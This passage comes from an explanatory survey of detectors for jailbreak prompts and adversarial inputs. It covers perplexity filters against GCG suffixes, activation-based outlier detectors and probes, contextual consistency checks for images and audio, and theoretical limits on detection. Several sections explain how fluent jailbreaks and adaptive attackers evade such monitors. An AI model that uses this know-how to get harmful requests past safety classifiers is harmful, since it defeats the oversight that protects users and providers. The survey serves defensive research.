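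Ordinary prompts are also more varied than the pictures in most image experiments, which are all the same size and belong to a known set of classes. A prompt can be a single word or a pasted book, and it may contain program code, a rare language or a table of sales figures. A detector has to accept all of these and still catch a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make the model answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

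### Perplexity

The simplest detectors for text measure how predictable a prompt is. A language model gives every token a probability based on the tokens before it, and perplexity summarises those probabilities. For a prompt x with t tokens,

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

If every token has a probability of 0.05, the perplexity is 20, the same as for a guess among 20 equally likely tokens. Gibberish has a much higher perplexity than fluent text.

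Because perplexity is an average, a long normal passage can hide a short strange one. Suppose a prompt has 90 tokens with a probability of 0.1 each, followed by ten with a probability of 0.0001 each. The first 90 tokens have a perplexity of 10 and the last ten have a perplexity of 10,000, but the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 20. Many filters therefore split the prompt into short windows and flag the prompt if any window passes the threshold. Even if the ten strange tokens straddle two ten-token windows, five in each, both windows have a perplexity of about 316.

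These filters became popular in 2023 after Zou and colleagues published greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an automated attack that searches for a string of tokens to append to a harmful request. The resulting suffix usually looks like gibberish.

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GCG to generate 1,407 prompts from 67 harmful requests, and added 79 human-written jailbreaks. They compared these with about 175,000 benign prompts, including instructions, reading-comprehension questions, code searches and conversations with GPT-4. They calculated the perplexity of every prompt with GPT-2, a small public model. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, and all those the researchers counted as real attacks had one above 200.

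Some benign prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were single words or short phrases, especially ones with code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives a GPT-2 perplexity of 136.60 for "This film is good" and 1,044.97 when "good" is misspelled as "goodd". The best single threshold that Alon and Kamfonas found was 997, so it would probably have flagged the misspelled sentence. One-word replies such as "ok" had no perplexity because GPT-2 had no earlier token to predict them from.

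GCG prompts are fairly long, since each contains a full request and a suffix, while many of the benign prompts with extreme perplexity scores were very short. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on each prompt's perplexity and length in tokens. It caught 355 of 359 GCG attacks. The published scores imply that it raised no more than two or three false alarms on about 26,000 benign prompts, whereas a perplexity threshold of 400 would have flagged roughly 270 of them, or 1%. The test was fairly easy, because the training and test sets drew their benign prompts from the same data sets and their attacks from the same program and the same 67 requests. The classifier also needed examples of attacks for training, so it isn't a pure outlier detector.

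Jain and colleagues used each model's own probabilities instead of GPT-2's. They tested five models with about seven billion parameters each against 20-token GCG suffixes. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain English. The whole-prompt filter let through 1% of the attacks on one model and none on the other four, and a filter with ten-token windows let through none at all.

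Both filters raised false alarms much more often than the two-number classifier. On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, the whole-prompt filter flagged an average of 6.3% of prompts and the windowed filter 8.9%. For the same prompts, the windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% on ChatGLM to 16.2% on Guanaco. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to drop one benign query in ten. They suggest that a provider could instead apply other defences to the flagged prompts, or use the flags as part of a wider effort to identify malicious users.

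### Harmful prompts in fluent language

Perplexity measures how improbable a prompt's wording is, and a harmful request can use ordinary wording. Jain and colleagues chose their threshold so that every plain request in AdvBench would pass, which leaves the model to refuse those requests. But many jailbreaks are also fluent. Their writers might invent a fictional setting or argue that the request is legitimate. The classifier that Alon and Kamfonas trained detected none of the 23 hand-written jailbreaks in its test set, because their perplexities were similar to those of normal prompts.

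*LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) reports how well perplexity separated benign prompts from nine types of hand-written jailbreak. The AUC was 97% for two types, but between 43% and 55% for three others, which is close to guessing. For another it was 10%, which means the benign prompts usually had higher perplexity than the jailbreaks. This can happen because a long, well-written set of instructions is often more predictable than a user's hurried question.

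*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found a similar result for attacks hidden in emails that a Gemini model retrieves. A perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable tokens but poorly against one that produces readable text.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured this gap on twelve families of published jailbreaks. They tested four chat models and set the threshold on real users' prompts so that about 5% of benign prompts would raise an alarm. A windowed perplexity filter caught every example of the SAA suffix attack on three of the four models. Its average detection rate across all twelve families was only 12% to 25%, depending on the model.

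### Modelling normal activations

Other detectors measure the model's internal activations instead of how predictable the prompt's wording is. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) describes the basic procedure, which is to run trusted prompts through the model, record the activations and fit a statistical model to them. The detector can then score a new prompt by how far its activations are from the trusted ones, for example using the Mahalanobis distance, as image detectors do.

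Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, avoid raw distances and use ranks. Their detector, MTK, has a reference bank of 800 benign prompts and 800 harmful ones, none of which are jailbreaks. At each layer of the model, it sorts all 1,600 by their distance from the new prompt and records the average rank of the ten nearest benign ones. For k benign neighbours, this average is

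r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) Σ mⱼ

where mⱼ is the number of harmful prompts that are closer than the j-th nearest benign one. If the ten nearest prompts are all benign, their ranks are 1 to 10 and r is 5.5. If four harmful prompts are closer than any benign one, the ranks are 5 to 14 and r is 9.5.

A prompt's trajectory is the list of these averages across the layers. Zhang and colleagues expected a jailbreak to have an unusual trajectory, near the harmful prompts in some layers and near the benign ones in others, because it surrounds a harmful request with text that encourages the model to comply. They fitted an isolation forest to the trajectories of benign prompts only. This method repeatedly splits the data at random and gives a high anomaly score to items that end up alone after only a few splits.

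MTK had an average AUC of 94% when tested on Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, all with seven or eight billion parameters, against ten types of jailbreak not used to fit it. The detection rate depended heavily on the false-positive rate allowed. MTK detected 93% of GCG jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 5%, 74% at 1%, and 19% at 0.1%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about baking a bomb-shaped cake. MTK flagged 2% of these at a setting that flagged 5% of ordinary prompts. Its reference bank included 200 such prompts as benign examples, which may have helped, although adding them to other detectors' training data often lowered their detection rates.

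Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, use no harmful examples. Their detector learns the distribution of acceptable prompts in a space where distance reflects meaning, and flags prompts that deviate significantly from it. They report state-of-the-art results on 18 benchmarks covering jailbreaks, hate speech and other harms, with up to 40 times fewer false positives than specialised safety models. They also report that a version trained only on safe English text worked in more than 14 languages without retraining.

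### From test prompts to real users

Results on benchmarks may not carry over to a service's actual traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues ran the released MTK code on the same four models and first set its threshold with 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, aiming for a 5% false-positive rate. On ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users, the rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%. They also tested five detectors on four models using thresholds set on Dolly. On WildChat, another collection of real prompts, the false-positive rate exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations.

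Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought MTK's false-positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but it also reduced detection. On Llama-2, the average detection rate across the twelve jailbreak families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. Much of the original detection performance had depended on a threshold that would have flagged nearly a quarter of real users' benign prompts.

Some of the worst failures occurred despite a high AUC. For SAA on Llama-3 the AUC was 91.8%, but the detector caught only 0.2% of the attacks. To see how, suppose that every attack had the same score and that 8% of benign prompts scored higher. The AUC would be 92%, yet a threshold that flagged only 5% of benign prompts would miss every attack. In such cases a small change in the threshold can greatly change how many attacks are caught. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of SAA prompts at a false-positive rate of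 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%.

Detection also depended on the choice of reference prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's harmful reference prompts with prompts that resembled SAA. On Llama-3, this raised the detection rate for SAA from 0.2% to 100% and lowered the average for the other eleven families from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered SAA detection from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

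They also found a problem with the reasoning behind MTK. On three of the four models, fewer harmful neighbours ranked ahead of the nearest benign ones for SAA prompts than for benign prompts. MTK measures how far a prompt departs from the usual trajectory, and an attack can depart from it by looking too benign as well as by looking harmful.

A threshold chosen for one model is of little use on another. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) sets its threshold at the 90th percentile of scores for safe samples, which was 0.075 for LLaVA and 0.041 for CogVLM.

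All of these false-positive and detection rates come from tests in which the attackers did not try to avoid the detector. Detection can fall steeply when attackers adapt to the detector, and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes methods based on a model's internal representations as vulnerable to obfuscation.

### Learning what is normal or what is harmful

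An outlier detector needs no examples of attacks, so it can catch a new kind of attack if that kind is unusual in the way the detector measures. But it can also flag harmless prompts that are unusual and miss harmful ones that look ordinary. A classifier trained on examples of harm can learn to allow a strange-looking chemistry table and flag a politely worded request for a weapon, but it may miss harms or disguises that its training examples did not include.

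Tehabsim and colleagues provide a fairly direct comparison. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of a model's activations, on the same 1,600 benign and harmful prompts that form MTK's reference bank. Neither detector had jailbreaks to learn from. These are the average detection rates over the twelve families, with thresholds set on real users' prompts:

| Model | Target false-positive rate | MTK | Linear probe | Windowed perplexity |
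|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 1% | 12.5% | 36.3% | 17.1% |
| | 5% | 57.0% | 70.5% | 25.2% |
| Llama-3 | 1% | 17.4% | 41.6% | 16.0% |
| | 5% | 74.2% | 68.3% | 23.3% |
| Mistral | 1% | 16.0% | 28.6% | 12.3% |
| | 5% | 60.8% | 50.6% | 21.3% |
| Vicuna | 1% | 36.9% | 18.8% | 8.5% |
| | 5% | 55.4% | 40.3% | 12.1% |

At a 5% false positive rate, MTK did better than the probe on three of the four models. At 1%, which is closer to what a large service could tolerate, the probe did better on three of the four, but it missed more than half of the attacks and caught no SAA prompts on any model. Perplexity had the lowest average in most rows but caught all the SAA prompts on three models, so it could be useful alongside another detector.

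Commercial systems train on far more relevant data. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to protect its Claude models. Its training data are synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a set of written rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every exchange between a user and the model. If it flags an exchange, a second stage examines that exchange with a probe and a separate language model trained as a classifier. Both stages can use the model's answer as well as the prompt, which helps when a request looks harmless until the model starts to answer it.

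Anthropic ran this system on production traffic in shadow mode, without letting it block anything. It flagged 0.05% of the traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. People hired to attack the system spent more than 1,700 hours on it, and none found a jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions.

That is a twentieth of the alarms that an outlier detector with a 1% false-positive rate would raise. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the outlier detector, because the trained classifier covers a narrow group of subjects that few customers ask about. The classifier isn't designed to detect a request for help with fraud, for instance, however obvious the intent. An outlier detector isn't limited to particular subjects, but it can catch the fraud request only if something about the request is unusual.

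Some detectors combine the two approaches. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) models several benign data sets and several malicious ones separately. It scores an input by its Mahalanobis distance from the nearest benign set minus its distance from the nearest malicious set, so a high score means the input is closer to the malicious data. For example, a harmless question about an obscure field might be 9 units from the nearest benign set and 12 from the nearest malicious one. An outlier detector with a threshold of 6 would flag it, but its contrastive score is −3, on the benign side of zero. This method could also miss a new kind of attack that is far from both groups but slightly closer to the benign one.

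## What does context reveal that an input alone does not?

"Speed-limit sign" is an ordinary label for an image model to give. It becomes suspicious if the sign stands beside a zebra crossing, where stop signs are far more common. A detector that compares each input or label with all the others can't use this information. A contextual detector can, because it scores how probable a behaviour b is given its context c:

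s(b | c) = −log p(b | c)

These invented counts describe 10,000 benign road signs, sorted by whether the same picture also shows a zebra crossing:

| Sign | Crossing in view | No crossing in view | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1,960 | 1,040 | 3,000 |
| Speed limit | 40 | 6,960 | 7,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

Suppose an attacker alters a stop sign beside a crossing so that the model labels it "speed limit". Across all the signs, "speed limit" has a probability of 0.70 and a score of 0.36 (using natural logarithms), while "stop" has a probability of 0.30 and a score of 1.20. Without context, the wrong label therefore looks more normal than the right one. With a crossing in view, the probability of "speed limit" is 40/2,000, or 0.02, so its score rises to 3.91, while the score for "stop" falls to 0.02.

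The conditional score also equals −log p(b, c) + log p(c), so it removes the part of the joint score that comes from the rarity of the context. If few pictures show a level crossing, the joint score will be high for all of them, while the conditional score will be high only for those with a sign that doesn't belong there.

The detectors below predict something from the context and use the difference between the prediction and what they observe as the anomaly score, rather than calculating this probability directly. Researchers usually describe these methods in terms of "consistency" or "dependency" rather than contextual anomaly detection, but the methods fit the 2009 definition by Chandola and colleagues, which covers any item that is unusual only in its context.

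### Other objects in a scene

In *Connecting the Dots*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) come closest to the vocabulary of outlier detection, describing their method as detecting context inconsistencies "as outliers". They defended Faster R-CNN, a model that picks out regions of a photograph that may contain an object and then labels each one. Their detector, SCEME, links every region to the others and to the scene as a whole. It gives each region a context profile, a list of numbers that describes the region's appearance and its relation to the rest of the picture.

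The researchers trained a separate auto-encoder on the benign profiles of each class. An auto-encoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, and it rebuilds unfamiliar inputs badly. The label that Faster R-CNN assigns to a region determines which auto-encoder checks it. SCEME therefore predicts the profile that should go with the scene and the label, and treats a large reconstruction error as a mismatch. If the altered stop sign gets the label "speed limit", the speed-limit auto-encoder must rebuild a profile typical of a junction.

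Li and colleagues tested attacks that relabelled an object, hid it or made a false one appear, using either digital noise or simulated stickers. Detection AUC was between 86.9% and 98.1% on PASCAL VOC, a photograph set with 20 object classes, and between 88.6% and 98.9% on the larger COCO set. A simpler model of which objects occur together, much like the table above, had an AUC of only 54.6% to 81.0% on the relabelling attacks and could not be used on the others.

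Much of SCEME's success came from the appearance of the region itself. At a false-positive rate of 10%, a version without the explicit relations detected 91% of 1,000 altered stop signs, and the full version detected 93%. The relations helped much more at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, raising detection from 33% to 54%. But these rates are per region, so the share of benign photographs with at least one false alarm would be higher.

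An attack on one object can also make its neighbours look suspicious. In one picture, the attack relabelled a horse, and SCEME flagged an unaltered person because the wrong label had changed that person's context. Li and colleagues report that this rarely happened.

### Neighbouring patches of an image

A segmentation model labels every pixel of a picture, for example as road, car or sky, and relies on the surrounding pixels to choose each label. Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, used this to build a detector that needs no training beyond setting a threshold. It cuts two overlapping patches at random from the picture, runs the model on each, and compares the labels in the overlap. The overlapping pixels are identical and only their surroundings differ, so the labels should match if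 the picture is unaltered. An adversarial change is often less effective in a separate patch, and the labels then disagree.

The detector measures agreement by intersection over union, which is the number of pixels that get a given label in both runs divided by the number that get it in at least one. If one run labels 100 pixels "car", the other labels 80, and 72 of these coincide, the agreement is 72 / (100 + 80 − 72), or about 0.67. The detector averages this over the labels and over several pairs of patches. The researchers set the threshold at the lowest agreement they found on a set of benign images.

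Xiao and colleagues tested the method on street scenes with two attacks, which made the model output either the outline of Hello Kitty or a single class for the whole picture. Against the Houdini attack, one pair of patches gave an AUC of 92% to 97%, and five or more pairs gave 100%. The AUC stayed near 100% when the attacker knew the method and optimised the attack on randomly chosen patches, which they attribute to the very large number of patches the detector could choose. However, both attacks replace most of the picture's labels, and a change to one small object would probably affect the average agreement between paired patches less.

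### Earlier and later parts of a recording

Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) applied a similar idea to speech recognition in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*. An attacker adds faint noise to a recording so that the model transcribes it as a chosen command. The detector transcribes the first half of the recording alone and compares the result with the start of the full transcript. The first half sounds the same in both cases, so its transcript should change little when the second half is present.

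The full transcript of one benign recording began "then good bye said the rats", and transcribing only the first half of the audio gave "then good bye said the raps". One of the six words differs, so the word error rate is 17%. An attack made the model output "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", but transcribing only the first half of that audio gave "he goes cancer". None of these words matches the first three words of the command, so the error rate is 100%.

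The researchers attacked 50 recordings from each of two collections, and the detector had an AUC of 93.0% on one and 93.6% on the other. A small neural network trained on benign and adversarial recordings scored only 64.5% and 71.2%. The researchers didn't test the detector on one-second spoken commands, because such short recordings have too little temporal structure.

They also tried attacks designed to evade the check. Altering the two halves separately failed, because the transcript of each half changed once they were joined. Optimising the noise for the whole recording and its first half together worked better, lowering the AUC to 60.7%. Against the same attack, the AUC was 95.7% when the detector cut the recording at two-thirds instead, and 88.9% when it cut at a random point. An attacker who prepared for three possible cuts lowered the AUC for random cuts to 78.5%.

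### Answers to altered copies

A photograph of a single object has no neighbouring objects to compare it with, but a provider can create a context by altering the photograph. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) reduced the number of colours or smoothed the image, then ran the classifier on the original and altered versions. The visible subject stays the same, so the classifier's probabilities should too. This is a loose use of "context", since the altered copies are not part of the circumstances in which the query arrived.

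The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, and ranges from 0 to 2. If the model gives the original 90% for "dog" and 10% for "cat", and gives the smoothed copy 20% and 80%, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. With several altered copies, the detector uses the largest score. The researchers set the thresholds using only benign images, but they chose which alterations to combine by comparing how the combinations performed on the attacks.

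| Data | Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0029 | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.1402 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 1.2128 | 85.9% | 8.3% |

The thresholds differ so much because smoothing barely affects how a handwritten digit is classified but can seriously affect how a colour photograph is. A score of 1.14 means that 57% of the probability has moved to other classes, and about one benign CIFAR-10 image in twenty exceeds it. At a false-positive rate of 1.28%, the detection rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 61.9%.

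The simplest attacks were the hardest to detect. On CIFAR-10, the combined detector caught 20.8% of successful FGSM images and 55.0% of successful BIM images, but it caught at least 98% of successful images from every version of the newer Carlini and Wagner attack. Xu and colleagues suspect that FGSM and BIM make changes too large for the alterations to remove. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that stronger versions of existing attacks could readily evade the combined detector with little visible distortion.

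Recent detectors still use altered copies of the input. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector for CLIP-style models measures how an image's similarities to a bank of prompts change when the image is slightly shifted, mildly blurred or changed in contrast. In one test on CIFAR-10, a version using basic statistics of those similarities caught 74.1% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%. Adding the stability measurements raised this to 88.3%, the largest gain from any single addition, and the full detector reached 92.9%. The full detector runs the image encoder four times, which took about 29 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 for a detector that uses only the model's confidence.

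### Several tasks, cameras and media

A car's software often analyses the same view in more than one way, so each result provides context for the others without altered copies of the image. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares the output of a model that draws boxes around objects with the output of a model that traces their outlines. If the outputs conflict about what is on the road, the image may be adversarial. The method needs no adversarial examples for training. *AD²* (2026) uses images from three cameras with overlapping views at two successive moments, but it learns what counts as consistent from labelled data.

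In a multimodal language model, the text of a query can serve as context for the picture. This can help reveal a harmful request that an attacker has split between the two so that neither looks harmful alone. In *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026) compare the model's predictions from the text alone, the picture alone, and both together. For benign queries, the two separate predictions are compatible and the combined one is stable. Their detector, FlowGuard, looks for queries whose combined prediction departs from what either part supports.

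### Missing or misleading context

A contextual detector needs enough examples of each behaviour in each context. Just 20 kinds of object, each present or absent, give more than a million possible scenes. Learned profiles reduce this problem, but Li and colleagues still trained auto-encoders for only 11 of COCO's 80 classes, those with the most examples.

A context check also works only if the attacker can't change the context. In the road-sign example, an attacker who also makes the model miss the zebra crossing moves the sign into the other column, where the probability of "speed limit" is 0.87, and its score falls from 3.91 to 0.14. The attacks on SCEME altered one object or one area of background and were not designed to evade the context check, but someone who uploads a picture to a service can alter all of it. Later work, such as *ADC* (2021), attacked such checks directly. Altering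 the picture can't change context from outside the query, such as account age.

Sometimes context is misleading even when the attacker isn't trying to evade the detector. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) found that attacks typically caused errors in at least six consecutive frames, so the model could give the same wrong answer for neighbouring frames. In audio, *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) found that all its attacks passed the check on the first part of a recording.

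An attacker can also choose a false answer that fits the scene. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) tested vision-language models with questions about objects that were absent from a picture but often appear in similar ones. It chose these objects by pointwise mutual information, log[p(b | c) / p(b)], the amount by which the context lowers the score of b. The models were accurate on random absent objects but less accurate on these plausible ones. A detector that relies on which objects occur together would probably have the same weakness and might accept a false knife beside a real fork.

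Genuine but unusual scenes cause the opposite error, a false alarm. A threshold low enough to flag "speed limit" beside a crossing would also flag the 40 genuine speed-limit signs in the table. If attackers had altered ten stop signs beside crossings, only ten of the 50 alarms would be for attacks.

*Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) found that multimodal models often gave inconsistent answers when the same information was presented as text, as an image and as a mixture of the two. The image's colour and resolution affected the results even when the model had read the words correctly. A detector that treats disagreement between text and image as a sign of attack could therefore flag a customer who uploads a screenshot of a question instead of typing it.

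## Why do detectors do worse against an attacker who knows them?

A detector that catches 95% of attacks may catch none of those sent by someone who has a copy of it. Suppose an attacker makes 100 altered versions of a photograph that all fool the classifier, and the detector would flag 95 of them. If the attacker doesn't know about the detector and sends one version at random, the detector has a 95% chance of catching it. An attacker with a copy of the detector can score all 100 versions in private and send one of the five it wouldn't flag. The attacker doesn't even need to know the threshold, because the version with the lowest anomaly score is always the safest choice.

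Attackers can also make evasion part of the search for an altered image. For a photograph x, they look for an altered version x̂ that maximises

ℓ(x̂) − λ s(x̂), with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε

where ℓ measures how wrong the classifier is, s is the anomaly score, λ sets the weight on evasion, and d(x, x̂) is the size of the change. *Learning to Verify* (2026), a paper about training a detector of this kind, warns that detectors can look effective against fixed attacks and then fail once the attacker includes their score in the objective.

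### Three levels of knowledge

The same detector can therefore have several detection rates, depending on what the attacker knows:

| The attacker knows | How they can prepare an input | What the detection rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the model nor the detector | Query the service, or attack a substitute model | Whether attacks made without inside knowledge look unusual |
| The model only | Follow the model's gradient | Whether the strongest ordinary attacks look unusual |
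| Both | Fool the model and lower the anomaly score together | Whether the attacker can find any undetected attack of the allowed size |

Most early results for image detectors belong in the middle row. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "white-box" more broadly, for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including any defences. That definition fits the bottom row.

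Knowing the detector doesn't always help an attacker. Adaptive attacks badly weakened Yang and colleagues' audio detector but barely affected Xiao and colleagues' patch comparison. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten published detectors and found adversarial examples much harder to detect than researchers had believed. Many of the detectors failed even against attackers who did not know about them.

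### Turning a detector into a classifier

Researchers began working on detection partly because it seemed easier than building a robust classifier, which gives the right label despite any small change to the input. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detection is not much easier in the worst case.

In his proof, a detector is a classifier that can reject an input instead of labelling it. It is robust on a picture x at distance ε if it labels the unaltered picture correctly and, for every altered version within distance ε, either gives the right label or rejects. Without the first condition, a detector that rejected everything would count as robust.

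The theorem concerns the share of pictures on which a detector is robust. If that share is 90% at distance ε, then anyone can use the detector to build a classifier, with no option to reject, that is robust on at least 90% of pictures at distance ε/2. The classifier handles a received picture x̂ as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts, return its label.
2. If it rejects, search the pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that picture.
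3. If there is no such picture, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust on a picture x, and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the label is right, because x̂ is within ε of x.

If the detector rejects x̂, the search must succeed, because the clean picture x is itself within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other accepted picture x′ first, but the triangle inequality limits how far x′ can be from x:

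d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector is robust within ε of x, and x′ is within that distance, so any label the detector gives x′ is right. The classifier therefore always returns the right label.

A number line can illustrate the argument, with the clean picture at 0 and the detector robust out to 8. The attacker moves the picture to 3, and the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches from −1 to 7 for a picture the detector accepts. It might find one at 6 before it reaches 0, but the label is still right because 6 is less than 8.

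Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because two flips can't turn one valid message into the other. But the receiver can correct only one flip, by choosing the nearest valid message. In general, a code that detects a given number of errors can correct half as many.

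### What the published results implied

The theorem can be used to check whether a claim about a detector is plausible. Tramèr imagines claims about two defences for CIFAR-10. One is a classifier with 90% accuracy when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 4/255, and the other is a detector with 90% accuracy at 8/255. Researchers would have doubted the first claim immediately, because the best such classifier at the time reached about 79%. The second would probably have seemed less remarkable, but it implies the first if we ignore the time needed to run the search.

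Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. Many papers report separate error rates instead of the share of pictures on which the detector is robust, so he calculated a lower bound on that share by subtracting the false-positive rate, the rate of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. For one CIFAR-10 detector, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5%, so the lower bound was 56%. The best classifier he knew of was robust on 10% of pictures at half the distance.

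Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than any then known. They include five detectors from earlier sections, shown here with the largest change each paper allowed, either per pixel or as a straight-line distance over the whole image:

| Detector | Data | Largest change (ε) | Implied accuracy at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues, outlier class | MNIST | 0.5 per pixel | 98% | 94% |
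| Ma and colleagues, local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST | 4.2 in total | 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues, density and uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 in total | 43% | 36% |
| Lee and colleagues, Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per pixel | 81% | 59% |
| Xu and colleagues, altered copies | ImageNet | 1.0 in total | 67% | 54% |

The two exceptions implied 66% where the best classifier reached 79%, and 30% where it reached 55%.

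None of the 14 papers claimed a breakthrough in robust classification, and Tramèr thinks it more likely that most of their detection results don't hold for all attacks. Most of the papers tested only fixed attacks, and the adaptive attacks that some tried were probably too weak. One MNIST detector appeared to withstand changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. With changes that large, an attacker could simply replace the image with one of another digit.

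His calculation assumes that the detection rate for a few fixed attacks holds for every attack of the same size. Some of the original papers may not have been intended to make so broad a claim. In that case the theorem doesn't contradict their measurements, but it shows that those measurements establish little about an attacker who knows the detector.

### How far the theorem reaches

The classifier in the proof is too slow to use because it must search every picture within a given distance of the input, which is an intractable optimisation problem when the detector is a neural network. A good detector might therefore exist even though no good practical classifier does. Tramèr cannot rule this out, but he points to evidence that robustness is limited mainly by the amount of training data, and his construction needs no more data than the detector did. On CIFAR-10, robust training methods already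 reach 100% accuracy on attacked versions of the training images, so they seem unlikely to be limited by computing power.

Halving the distance leaves detection with a real advantage. Tramèr also proved the converse of his theorem, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a slow detector robust at ε. The detector rejects a picture x̂ if any picture within ε/2 of it gets a different label. An attack at distance ε can pass with a wrong label only if the classifier gives that label to everything within ε/2 of x̂, including the point halfway back to the clean picture. But that point is within ε/2 of the clean picture, where a robust classifier gives the right label, so the attack cannot pass. The detector also rejects some clean pictures near a boundary between classes.

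Defences with mathematical guarantees fit this pattern closely. With the techniques of the time, a certified detector could handle changes about twice as large as a certified classifier could, for roughly the same accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison was provably right on 39% of images for changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, and a certified detector achieved 37% at 8/255. The classifier figure at 8/255 was 33%, and the detector figure at 16/255 was 32%.

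The theorem does not cover average performance. The detector in the opening example is not robust on its photograph, because five of the 100 altered versions get through, but it stops 95% of attackers who choose a version at random. Such attackers exist. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector for phishing websites, which found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the system had marked as uncertain. Their makers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring, not optimisation. A provider facing such attackers has good reason to care about the detection rate for ordinary attacks.

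The proof also requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality. The size of an adversarial patch, such as a sticker on a road sign, doesn't qualify, because two small patches in opposite corners of a picture make a combined change that no single small patch can cover. Jailbreak prompts fit even less well, since attackers can rewrite the whole prompt and a request can have many acceptable answers. The proof also assumes that the detector uses only the query, so the theorem doesn't apply to a detector that uses other information, such as the age of the account.

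Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, build computing power into the theory. They define a transferable attack as a batch of inputs that every defender with limited computing power answers badly and flags about as often as a natural batch. It is usually easy to meet one of these conditions alone, either with nonsense inputs that may get wrong answers but look strange, or with natural inputs that look normal but get right answers.

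Their main result for classification applies to any task that a learner can master with a budget of roughly √S. For each such task, there is a transferable attack of size S that beats every defender with a budget well below √S, or a defence of size S that holds against every attacker with a budget well below √S, or both. If S is a trillion operations, √S is a million.

In the first case, keeping the detector secret doesn't help, because the attacker sends the batch without having seen the model or the detector. But the guarantees are loose. For one choice of constants, the attack is guaranteed to cause errors on only 21% of its inputs, and the defence may give wrong answers to up to 54% of an attacker's inputs without flagging the batch at a noticeably different rate.

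The result doesn't carry over fully to generative tasks, where an input can have many valid answers. Gluch and colleagues construct a task for which, under cryptographic assumptions, a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input succeeds where every fixed model trained with the same resources fails. Their proof doesn't establish that moderating a chatbot is such a task.

### Errors inside the normal data

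Tramèr's theorem doesn't show where the undetected attacks are. Many outlier detectors assume that adversarial images lie off the data manifold, the thin region that holds natural images. To evade such a detector, an attacker needs to find an image inside that region that the classifier gets wrong. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues built an artificial data set to test whether such images exist.

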